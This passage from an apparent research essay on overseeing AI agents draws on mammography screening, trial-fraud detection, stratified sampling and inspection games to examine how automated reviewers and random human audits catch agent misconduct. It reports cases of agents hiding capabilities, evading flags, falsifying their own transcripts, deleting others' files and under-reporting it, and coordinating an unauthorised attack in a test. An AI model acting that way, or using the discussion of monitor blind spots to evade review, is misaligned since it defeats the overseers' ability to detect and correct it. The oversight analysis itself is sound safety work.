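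| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a ratio of up to 1.20, so the new method was narrowly non-inferior, but they did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

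The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups probably started with similar numbers of tumours, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them early benefits patients whose cancers would have become dangerous, but harms those whose cancers would never have caused problems. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring.

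In MASAI, the software marked suspicious areas as well as allocating the readings. The allocation explains the reduction in work, but the marks may explain much of the increase in cancers found. The trial can't separate their effects on detection.

Lång and colleagues report results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI-supported group, which shows what different thresholds would have achieved.

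| Mammograms above the threshold | Number | Share of all detected cancers | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high risk (about the top 1%) | 490 | 56% | 4 |
| Score of 10 | 2,875 | 85% | 14 |
| Score of 8 or more | 9,226 | 98% | 39 |
| All with a score | 39,690 | 100% | 163 |

Detected cancers were 74 times as common among mammograms scoring 10 as among the rest. The highest ratio in TEMPER was 2.4. People still had to use their judgement at the top of the ranking. The researchers told radiologists to recall every woman in the extra-high-risk group unless the finding was obviously false, and the radiologists recalled only 39% of the group.

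The ratio of 74 somewhat overstates how well the software picks out mammograms with cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and they knew the score, so they were more likely to catch a cancer than a single radiologist reading a mammogram with a reassuring score of 3.

Interval cancers are a harder test because radiologists had not found them at screening. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of cancers that radiologists had detected scored 10, compared with only 45% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers are not visible at screening, so no software could catch them all. A score that puts 45% of them in roughly the top tenth is still very useful.

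*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The share of radiologist-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with the newer version, while the share of interval cancers that did so barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The software had become better at finding the cancers radiologists already find, but not the ones they miss. The newer version's AUC of 0.928 doesn't show this. An AI company that grades each new automated reviewer by its agreement with human readers could similarly measure steady progress even if the reviewer got no better at catching what those readers miss.

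At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, whatever its score, but an AI company's automated reviewer usually determines whether anyone looks at a session at all. MASAI is therefore good evidence for using a score to decide which mammograms get a second reader, and much weaker evidence for leaving low-scoring cases unread. If nobody had read the mammograms scoring 1 to 7, 77% of the total, the programme would have missed six of the 244 cancers it detected, as well as any others a second reader might have found there.

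### Which of the mammography score's advantages agent review shares

An automated reviewer is more like the mammography software than like TEMPER's triggers, because it examines the transcript in which the misconduct should appear. TEMPER's staff had to guess what a visit would reveal from signs such as late forms and known protocol breaches. On labelled transcripts, automated reviewers do about as well as the mammography software. Hall and Thompson's best models caught around 80% of cases in which agents hid their abilities and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, which gives a risk ratio of about 76 if agents rarely hide their abilities.

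That result may not carry over to an agent company's real traffic, because the mammography software had several advantages. Its developers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and more than 10,000 cancers with biopsy results. Some of those cancers were visible on earlier mammograms but overlooked by radiologists, so the software could also learn from cases that people had missed.

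AI companies can collect plenty of examples of common misconduct, such as agents overstating their success, but they have to construct most of their examples of the worst failures. The automated reviewer therefore learns those failures largely from what staff imagine a dangerous session looks like.

A score can go wrong in a new setting even when it is used to detect breast cancer, which changes very little from year to year and does not adapt to the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography software, which did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, the distribution of the data had shifted and they had to reset the threshold.

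Agents change much faster than that. A company may replace its main model several times a year, and each new model behaves differently, so a threshold that suited the old one may flag far too much or too little. A model may also learn to avoid flags, which is why Anthropic modified the classifier for its training environments. Companies can deal with ordinary drift by checking and resetting the threshold for each model, but this won't help against an agent that has learned to make a dangerous session look harmless, because that session may score lower than thousands of harmless ones.

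The clearest advantage breast cancer screening has over agent review is that missed cases are often confirmed later. When screening misses a cancer, the patient often finds a lump, a biopsy confirms the diagnosis, and the cancer registry records it. Researchers only have to wait two years and match the registry to their list of participants. Some agent failures also come to light later, such as when owners notice that their jobs have been deleted. But if an agent quietly weakens a security setting or misreports an experiment, people may never find out, and the company will go on counting that session as harmless.

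Companies can still learn from the misses they later discover. The MASAI team is storing its mammograms to test new versions of the software on cases whose outcome it already knows. An AI company could do the same with its transcripts if it keeps them long enough. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, so a company that deleted its transcripts after one month could not have used that incident to test its next reviewer.

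## Why some unflagged actions should be examined at random

An AI company can estimate how much its automated reviewer misses by having people examine a random sample of unflagged sessions. Because the selection is random, an agent also can't be sure of avoiding examination just by looking harmless.

### What a clean sample can rule out

In an invented example, a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions in a week, and the automated reviewer flags 600 of them. People examine all 600 and find 12 real problems. The reviewer's precision is therefore 2%, but nobody knows its recall, because the other 999,400 sessions could contain anywhere from zero to thousands of problems.

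Suppose people also examine 600 random unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong. If a share x of the unflagged sessions were bad, the chance of drawing 600 good ones would be (1 − x)^600. That chance falls to 5% when x is about 0.5%, so 0.5% is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n when people examine n sessions and find nothing wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug developers use the rule when a feared side effect has not appeared in a trial.

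In the example, 0.5% of the unflagged sessions is about 5,000. Even after people read 600 of those sessions and find no problems, the company can't rule out that its automated reviewer caught 12 problems and missed about 5,000.

| Bad sessions among 600 random unflagged ones | Estimated number missed that week | 95% interval for the number missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
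| 0 | 0 | 0 to 5,000 | 100% | 0.24% to 100% |
| 1 | 1,700 | 42 to 9,200 | 0.7% | 0.13% to 22% |
| 12 | 20,000 | 10,000 to 35,000 | 0.06% | 0.03% to 0.12% |

A single bad session in the sample reduces the estimated recall from 100% to 0.7%, and the interval around that estimate is very wide. In the last row, problems occur in 2% of unflagged sessions, as severe overstatement of success did in Zhang's coding sessions. At that rate, reading 600 unflagged sessions gives a usable estimate of how many problems the reviewer misses.

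Rare problems require impractically large samples. To bring the upper limit on the rate of missed problems down to one in 100,000, people would have to examine about 300,000 sessions and find nothing. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 a week, that would take 115 years. About 260,000 sessions would be enough if they all came from the same week, because the sample would then cover a quarter of that week's sessions. Even after finding nothing in a sample that large, ten missed problems could remain in each week, and with 12 caught, recall could be as low as 55%.

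Measuring a rare problem takes even more readings than ruling it out. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculate in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 random readings. By the same formula, estimating a rate of one in 100,000 would take 9.6 million readings, which is every session in the example for nearly ten weeks.

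All these figures assume that people recognise a bad session when they read one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If people notice only half of the bad sessions they read, the upper limit after finding none in 600 doubles to 1%, or about 10,000 sessions.

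### Miss rates that are easy to misread

Researchers sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from a sample of unflagged cases. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents revealed something about their owners. Annotators read 361 random posts that the model had not flagged and found disclosures in six. The paper calls this a false negative rate of 1.7% and concludes that missed disclosures are rare.

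A false negative rate normally means the share of real cases that a check misses, which is one minus recall. The 1.7% is instead the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. Recall also depends on how many posts the model flagged. Annotators confirmed 77% of a sample of flagged posts, so recall would be about 82% if there were ten unflagged posts for every flagged one, and about 32% if there were 100.

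Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less informative about rare problems. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. To show why the definition matters, Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones. In the invented example, an automated reviewer that flagged nothing could be over 99% accurate.

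### What a company gains by dividing sessions into strata

A company can make 600 readings much more useful by first deciding where a missed problem would do the most harm. Suppose that in 5,000 of the unflagged sessions, the agent could change systems that other people rely on. If people examine 600 of those sessions and find nothing, the upper limit is still 0.5%, but 0.5% of 5,000 is only 25 sessions. If the 600 sessions came from the whole platform instead, there could still be up to 5,000 missed problems.

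But people then learn nothing about the other 994,400 sessions. They will usually want to read some of those too, and then they have to combine the results correctly. Suppose they read 300 sessions from each stratum and find three bad ones among those with write access and none among the rest. Pooling the results gives three in 600, which would mean 5,000 missed problems in the week. That estimate is far too high because people read a much larger share of the small stratum.

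The correct method is to weight each stratum's rate by the stratum's share of all the sessions:

estimated overall rate = (N₁/N) × p₁ + (N₂/N) × p₂ + … + (N_L/N) × p_L

Here L is the number of strata, N is the total number of unflagged sessions, N₁ is the number in the first stratum, and p₁ is the share of sessions read from that stratum that were bad. The other strata follow the same pattern. In the example, 1% of 5,000 plus 0% of 994,400 gives an estimate of 50 missed problems. The weighting corrects the estimate but leaves most of the uncertainty, because finding no problems in 300 sessions from the large stratum is still compatible with a rate of up to 1% there, or nearly 10,000 missed problems.

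The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of readings among strata so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible:

n_h = n × N_h σ_h / (N₁σ₁ + N₂σ₂ + … + N_Lσ_L)

In this formula, n is the total number of readings, n_h is the number that stratum h should get, N_h is the number of sessions in the stratum, and σ_h is the standard deviation within it. When each session is either good or bad, σ_h is the square root of p_h × (1 − p_h), where p_h is the true rate of bad sessions in the stratum. A stratum gets more readings if it is larger or if its sessions are more evenly split between good and bad.

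| Unflagged sessions | Number | Assumed rate of bad sessions | σ | Share of 600 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had write access to shared systems | 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.0995 | 82 |
| All others | 994,400 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0032 | 518 |

People would read the small stratum about 31 times as densely as the large one, but most readings would still go to the large one. This allocation is right if the company wants to know how many problems the reviewer misses and all problems are equally bad. To estimate the total harm instead, the company can multiply each N_h by the harm that one missed problem would do in that stratum. If a problem in the small stratum were counted as ten times as harmful, that stratum would get 368 of the 600 readings.

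The formula also requires the company to know the rates it is trying to measure. Wei and colleagues suggest a pilot in which people read a few sessions from each stratum, estimate the rates from those, and divide the remaining readings accordingly. They add one imaginary bad case and one imaginary good case to each pilot so that a stratum whose pilot found no bad cases still gets some readings. On six Reddit forums, where personal attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of visible comments, using strata and pilots reduced the reading needed by 15% to 42%.

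That method would work badly for dangerous agent sessions. If people read 50 sessions from each stratum and all were clean, the estimated problem rates would be the same. The formula would then divide the 600 readings by stratum size alone, and the stratum with write access would get three of them. When problems are rare, a pilot of practical size won't show how often they occur in each stratum, so a company has to choose its reading rates by judging what could go wrong.

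That judgement can be mistaken. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* found that studies in the highest risk class tended to have fewer monitoring findings than the others. The Basel team behind the study concluded that its risk classification gave too little weight to the factors that most increased findings. There were only nine high-risk studies, the team judged the pattern from graphs, and most findings were minor, so a serious error could still have been most dangerous in a high-risk study. But the team could notice the mismatch only because monitors had visited studies in every class, so an AI company should read at least a few sessions from its "safe" strata too.

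### Using risk scores without trusting them

Instead of dividing sessions into a few strata, a company can give each session its own chance of selection, higher for those that look riskier. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, samples content this way every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules.

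Pinterest's software gives each item a weight equal to the number of times users saw it multiplied by a risk score. Items with higher weights are more likely to enter the sample. When calculating the overall rate, the software counts each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item with a one in 1,000 chance stands for ten times as many items as one with a one in 100 chance. The software also adds a small constant to every risk score so that even an item with a score of zero can be selected.

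With this method, the share of violations in Pinterest's samples was 6 to 11 times as high as in samples weighted by views alone. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that was much worse at separating violations from ordinary content, the average estimate hardly changed, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. A company that read only content scoring above a threshold would not have had this protection against a worse score.

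Relying too heavily on the score to select items makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, the interval around the estimate became nearly three times as wide as with the plain score. Low-scoring items then had such a small chance of selection that any violation found among them carried a huge weight in the estimate.

This is a serious problem if an agent hides what it does, because the sessions that matter most may have the lowest scores. Suppose a week contains 20 such sessions and each has a one in 100,000 chance of selection. In 99.98% of weeks, people would draw none of them and the estimate would be zero. About once in 5,000 weeks, they would draw one and the estimate would be 100,000. The estimates would average out to the correct 20, but only over thousands of weeks, which is too long for any company to wait. The smallest chance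 of selection therefore has to be large enough for people to find such sessions within a reasonable time.

### Having a second model read the sample

Pinterest makes large samples practical by having language models judge the sampled items. The models process more than a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human review. An AI company could similarly have a second, more thorough model read 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions.

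False alarms are the main difficulty, as they are for the first reviewer. If one unflagged session in 100,000 were bad, the 300,000 sessions would contain three bad ones. A model that wrongly marked one harmless session in 1,000 would produce about 300 false alarms.

A company can accept that, since people can examine 303 sessions but not 300,000. If all 303 were harmless, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged session in 100,000 contains a problem *that the second model would have marked*. That qualification matters a great deal if the two models are closely related, since both may miss the same problems. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to people for this reason, and an AI company would also need people to read some sessions that neither model had marked.

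### Fraud at trial sites

Random samples measure ordinary mistakes well because nobody is trying to keep those mistakes out of the sample, but trial sponsors occasionally have to deal with people who try to do so.

The best-documented case is the Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2), which compared treatments in 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995. One centre enrolled 438 of them. Most were real patients who had had strokes or similar attacks, but they never received the trial drugs. The blood samples the centre sent in were mixtures of blood from a few people. A court eventually convicted the investigator.

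Source data verification (SDV) is a weak defence against this kind of fraud, since invented values pass as long as the form and the record agree. The sponsor confirmed the fraud through blood chemistry, which the investigator could not fabricate on paper.

De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tested whether statistics alone would have led the sponsor to the fraudulent centre. An analyst who did not know where the fraud was, or what kind it was, ran 838 statistical tests on each centre's data. Five of the 60 centres stood out, and the fraudulent one ranked second. It had reported serious adverse events but no minor ones, and its patients' pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results varied much too little. The centre that ranked first was innocent and stood out because its patients were older and sicker.

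The researchers repeated the analysis on earlier and earlier versions of the data. The centre already stood out in May 1991, when it had reported a quarter of its eventual data, although it ranked fourth at that point. The trial's own team began a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. Statistical monitoring might therefore have revealed the fraud a year or more sooner. The data had been cleaned up before the researchers' analysis, which probably made the fraud easier to see, and several of the researchers worked for CluePoints, a company that sells statistical monitoring software. Because the analysis tested the method on one known fraud, it can't show how many others the method would miss.

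Some signs of fraud are the opposite of the signs that usually send a monitor to a site. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, a study whose organisers considered invented data the greatest risk to its quality, treated few missing values, few data queries and few adverse events as suspicious. TEMPER's triggers, by contrast, included many missing values and unanswered queries. A doctor who invents patients can fill in every box on time and get a low trigger score. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* (Kirkwood and Hackshaw, 2011) describes programs that look for other traces, such as visits dated on public holidays, too many numbers ending in the same digit, and values too close to the average.

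These checks work because people are bad at inventing realistic data. In ESPS2 they did far better than chance, since five centres picked at random would have included the fraudulent one only one time in 12. But an AI model may be much better than a doctor at inventing a plausible record. The checks can also miss a fault that many agents share. De Viron and colleagues warn that in trials this can happen once the fault affects more than a fifth of the data.

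Random selection fills part of this gap. A forger who knows every statistical test can produce data that pass them all, but can't use that knowledge to avoid a random visit. A monitor who only compares two forged documents during the visit will learn nothing, so they also have to check something the forger doesn't control. For AI agents, the closest thing to the blood samples is a log that the affected computer system itself keeps.

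### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied how to choose inspections when the inspected party is trying to break the rules without being caught. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, including cases where the inspected party falsifies the data. The basic game, as described in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), has two players with two choices each. In AI agent review, the players are an agent and a company.

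| | Company examines the session | Company does not examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks the rule | Agent gets G − P, company gets R − C | Agent gets G, company gets 0 |
| Agent keeps the rule | Agent gets 0, company gets −C | Both get 0 |

G is what the agent gains by breaking the rule, and P is its penalty if the company catches the violation. C is the cost of examining a session, and R is the value to the company of catching a violation. The game assumes that P is larger than G, that R is larger than C, and that examining a session always reveals any violation in it.

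Neither side can safely follow a fixed strategy. If the company never examines a certain kind of session, the agent can break the rule there and always gain G. If the company examines every session, the agent complies, and the company wastes money on examinations that find nothing.

Suppose instead that the company examines a random share y of sessions. An agent that breaks the rule gains G but has probability y of receiving a penalty P, so its average gain is G − yP. It loses on average when y is above G/P. If the penalty is ten times the gain, examining just over 10% of sessions is enough.

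If people read only flagged sessions, an agent that can tell what the automated reviewer flags can stay below the threshold. Its chance of being caught, y, is then zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter it. Random examination raises y above zero for every session, but only slightly at realistic rates. Reading 600 of 999,400 unflagged sessions deters an agent only if the penalty is more than about 1,700 times the gain. If people read one session in a million, the penalty has to be a million times the gain, or two million times if they also overlook half of the violations they read.

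When the company and the agents keep adjusting to each other, a larger penalty lets the company examine fewer sessions but does not change the rate of violations. The company has no reason to change how often it examines sessions once the expected benefit of examining one equals its cost, C. If catching a violation is worth R to the company, this happens when agents break the rule in a share C/R of sessions, which does not depend on the penalty.

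Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated populations of limited size in which players copy whoever is doing better. Large penalties did reduce violations in these simulations, but when inspectors were very scarce, the outcome depended on the starting rate of violations rather than the penalty. If that rate was below C/R, inspectors stopped inspecting because they rarely caught anyone, and eventually everyone broke the rules.

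A company that can read 50 sessions a week faces a similar danger. Random examination will usually find nothing, so it will look like a waste of time, and somebody will suggest using the hours for flagged sessions instead. Unlike the simulated players, agents don't copy each other's successes, so the simulation can't predict what agents would do next. But it does show why a company shouldn't decide whether to keep reading at random based only on how much it has found recently.

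### Committing to a random schedule in advance

An inspector can avoid this problem by committing to an inspection rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to use over a longer period and announces the probability of each inspection beforehand. The inspector decides when to inspect using a random device that the other side can check, such as a roulette wheel. With the right probabilities, the inspected party obeys the rules while any inspections remain, but breaks them at every opportunity once none are left.

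If an inspector has one inspection to use in ten weeks, the inspected party intends one violation, and the penalty equals the gain, von Stengel's solution is to inspect in the first week with probability 1/11. If no inspection has happened, the probability rises to 1/10 in the second week, 1/9 in the third, and so on to 1/3 in the ninth, with a certain inspection in the tenth. This makes the inspected party indifferent between breaking the rule now and waiting, and the inspector can make waiting the better choice by inspecting very slightly more often. But if the inspection happens in week four, nothing prevents a violation in week five.

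AI companies can largely avoid that weakness because they keep transcripts. Von Stengel's inspector has to be present when the violation happens, but a company can wait until the end of the week and sample from everything its agents did. No agent can then know during a session that the week's readings have been used up. The company can also examine old sessions later. For this to work, the company has to sample from a complete list, and people have to draw the sample with a real random number generator, because anyone who picks sessions by hand will tend to avoid the long and boring ones.

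Publishing the rate is useful in von Stengel's model because the rate is high enough to deter misconduct. But publishing a rate of 0.02% would encourage anyone who wants to hide misconduct. A company that can't read enough sessions to deter misconduct everywhere should therefore read more where an agent would have most to gain from misbehaving. This can conflict with Neyman's formula, which may assign most of the readings to a huge stratum of dull sessions.

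### Whether being caught costs an AI agent anything

Random audits deter people. The best evidence comes from an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to a random selection from both groups, threatening an audit. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report.

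Neither had any effect on income that employers, banks or others had already reported to the authority. The audits found almost no evasion of that income, but substantial evasion of self-reported income. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to an employer's report is a log that the agent can't edit, while the agent's own account of its work is more like self-reported income. The Danish results suggest that recording more of what agents do in such logs may achieve more than reading more of the agents' accounts.

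Taxpayers lose money when an audit catches them, but it isn't obvious what an agent loses. A company can end the session, withdraw the model or retrain it, but these penalize a model only if they prevent something it wants. A model with no goals beyond its present task has little to lose once the task is done, so the penalty P may be close to zero. If P is smaller than the gain G, even examining every session will not deter the model.

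Researchers have only begun to test whether the classical theory of deterrence, in which compliance rises with the size and likelihood of the penalty, describes language models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets out the theory and notes that earlier work had not systematically tested it on them. The theory doesn't always describe people. In a study by Gneezy and Rustichini that the paper cites, daycare centres introduced a fine for late pickups, and more parents came late because they treated the fine as a price.

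There is some evidence that models react to how people choose what to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had five language models report which factors had influenced a result. One audit rule, proportional auditing, gave the models an incentive to leave out real causes, and under that rule they more often reported that a real cause had no influence. The effect was strong when the researchers spelled out the incentive and weaker when the models had to infer it from feedback over several rounds. This supports the worry that models may exploit a predictable selection rule. It is weaker evidence that random selection would deter them, because the models were responding to a score in a game they had been asked to play.

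*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits curb models' tendency to collect reward they have not earned. Its main experiments ran in a sandbox on models with one to two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An audit that changes a model's reward during training can change its behaviour whether or not the model cares about being caught, because training strengthens whatever earns more reward. An audit after deployment has no such effect unless the company uses the result to retrain the model. Retraining also carries the risk that the model learns to avoid detection instead of the misconduct, a problem Anthropic had to deal with in its training environments.

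A company therefore shouldn't count on random examination to deter its agents, but it can still use it to catch them. Suppose a model hides something in one unflagged session in 10,000, or about 100 sessions a week in the invented example. People who read 600 random unflagged sessions a week would have about a 6% chance of drawing one of them in any given week, and an even chance of drawing at least one within 12 weeks. By then the model would have hidden something about 1,200 times. But the same model runs in all those sessions, so if people recognise what they are looking at, the company can search its stored transcripts for the rest and withdraw or retrain the model, even if the risk of being caught didn't deter it.

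If the model acts only once, in one unflagged session, the chance that people draw that session is 0.06%. The chance rises to 12% if the session is among the 5,000 with write access and people choose all 600 sessions they read from that group.

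## What a deep examination covers and how often it errs

A company can select the right sessions and still learn nothing if the people who read them don't recognise the problems. What they notice depends on what they look at and what they expect to find.

### From the task to a graded judgement

Suppose again that a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent reports that it deleted 40 old files. Someone who examines the session in depth must establish six things.

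| Step | What the reader establishes | What the reader might find |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the user asked for and evidently wanted | The user wanted space and did not say whose files could go |
| Permissions | What the agent could do and what it had authority to do | It could delete anything on a shared disk, but the user owned only one folder |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did and what changed as a result | Six of the 40 files belonged to another team |
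| Report | Whether the agent's account is accurate and complete | The number was right, but the report left out the other team's files |
| Related sessions | Whether other agents were involved or did the same thing | Another agent had cleared the same disk two days earlier |
| Judgement | How serious the problem is, with reasons | Serious, because the agent never checked who owned the files |

The reader needs more than the agent's final answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Even the full transcript may not show who owned the files. Trębacz says that even the very experienced software engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate its code reviewer found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when the code wasn't theirs. So a reader should be able to question the person who set the task and the people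 whose systems the agent changed.

Clinical trial audits are a good model for the rest of the procedure. For each trial in ADAMON, Brosteanu and colleagues wrote a manual listing the requirements to check and the violations that counted as major. Where possible, the same two auditors covered all of a trial's sites. Other team members, who didn't know which kind of monitoring a site had received, then compared the findings with the manual and discussed doubtful ones with the auditors.

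Researchers have begun to examine agent transcripts in a similar way. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people graded violations on a scale that separates a clear violation (2) from one that also had an impact (3). In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person judged 30 cases that an AI judge had also judged, without seeing its verdicts or knowing which model had produced each transcript. The person followed a written rubric, gave a reason for each answer, and could mark a case as a "tough call" or answer "can't tell".

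The rubric did not prevent every mistake. It counted any file edit made while answering as a violation, but the person ignored some edits that seemed unimportant. A written reason at least makes such mistakes easier to trace. An AI company could also hide from its readers whether a session came from a flag, a random sample or a set of planted test cases.

ADAMON's average of 2.6 hours per patient seems to include both auditors' time, since 523 eight-hour auditor days divided by 1,618 patients gives the same figure. At that rate, examining 50 sessions a week would take 130 hours, which is more than three people's full-time work. But some sessions are far longer than a patient's file, and reading those in full would take unreasonably long.

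### Why one action, or even one session, can be too little to read

An action can look harmless when its purpose lies in another agent's session. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the clearest example, the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its cybersecurity test from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

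The investigators read across sessions and found that one agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and that the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. They picked 30 agents at random, and nine had at some point received work that led back to this coordinator. A person who read only one of those nine transcripts would have seen an agent doing what another agent had asked, with little sign of how large the project was.

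Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that the group could learn from the results. Viewed alone, such a session looks like a clumsy agent broke its own software. The messages show that the agent volunteered or that others pressed it to take part.

Even the investigators at first mistook one recurring name in the messages for a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually the coordinator's.

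To reconstruct events, they traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them. They also drew 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Readers at an AI company could do the same wherever one agent can leave something for another, such as in a shared folder or code repository.

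The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196 more, chosen because the agents had used the message board, and METR substantially revised its report. The original search had missed many agents connected to the suspicious actions.

Connections between sessions make random reading more useful. If 1,200 of a million sessions belonged to one such group, people who read 600 sessions at random would have a 51% chance of drawing at least one from the group. Following its messages could then lead them to the rest.

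The transcript itself may be inaccurate, though. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of such falsification but could not rule out subtler ones. When a session matters, reviewers should compare its transcript with logs that the agent could not change.

Most of the transcripts were also extremely long, often many millions of tokens. A million tokens, which are the short pieces of text that models process, is very roughly 750,000 words and would take a person about 50 hours to read. So the three investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI.

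### Why people miss rare problems

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed a blast cell, a cancerous type. When one image in ten showed a blast cell, the students missed 51.1% of the blast cells on average.

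*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but there was no clear sign that they became worse at telling targets from other things. The shift in how much evidence they demanded was very large, about 1.8 standard deviations, though small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, so the true average may be lower. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

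Few of those studies tested rates below 1%, and dangerous agent sessions are probably much rarer than that. But the participants were searching images, usually for a few seconds each, while a reader of an agent transcript has hours to follow what happened. There seems to be no equivalent experiment with transcripts.

Transcript readers could also drift the other way and become too strict. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied gradually, without learning whether they were right. As clear examples of a category became rarer, people began to include milder ones. Someone who looks for "reckless" behaviour and seldom learns whether their judgments were right may therefore start to flag trivial lapses. A scale with written examples might keep the standard steady, but that is a guess.

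The closest experiment with AI agents suggests that the rarity of defects only partly explains why people miss them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

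In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company should therefore also send a second reader some of the cases that the first reader felt sure about.

Time was a better guide to whether participants dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference may be the time it took to repair the code, so the result doesn't prove that slower reading finds more defects.

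Programming skill also helped. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of transcripts, a company should choose readers who know the systems an agent worked on, even if they rarely use agents.

An obvious failure made people more careful only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Readers who have just uncovered a serious incident may likewise be most alert for only a short time.

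### Planted cases and second readers

Several obvious remedies don't work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier failures, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of experiments that tested seven remedies. The only one that increased detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms.

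Becker and colleagues tested the effect of mixing planted cases with real ones. Students searched displays for either of two letters, each present in about a tenth of the real displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was, detection in the real displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

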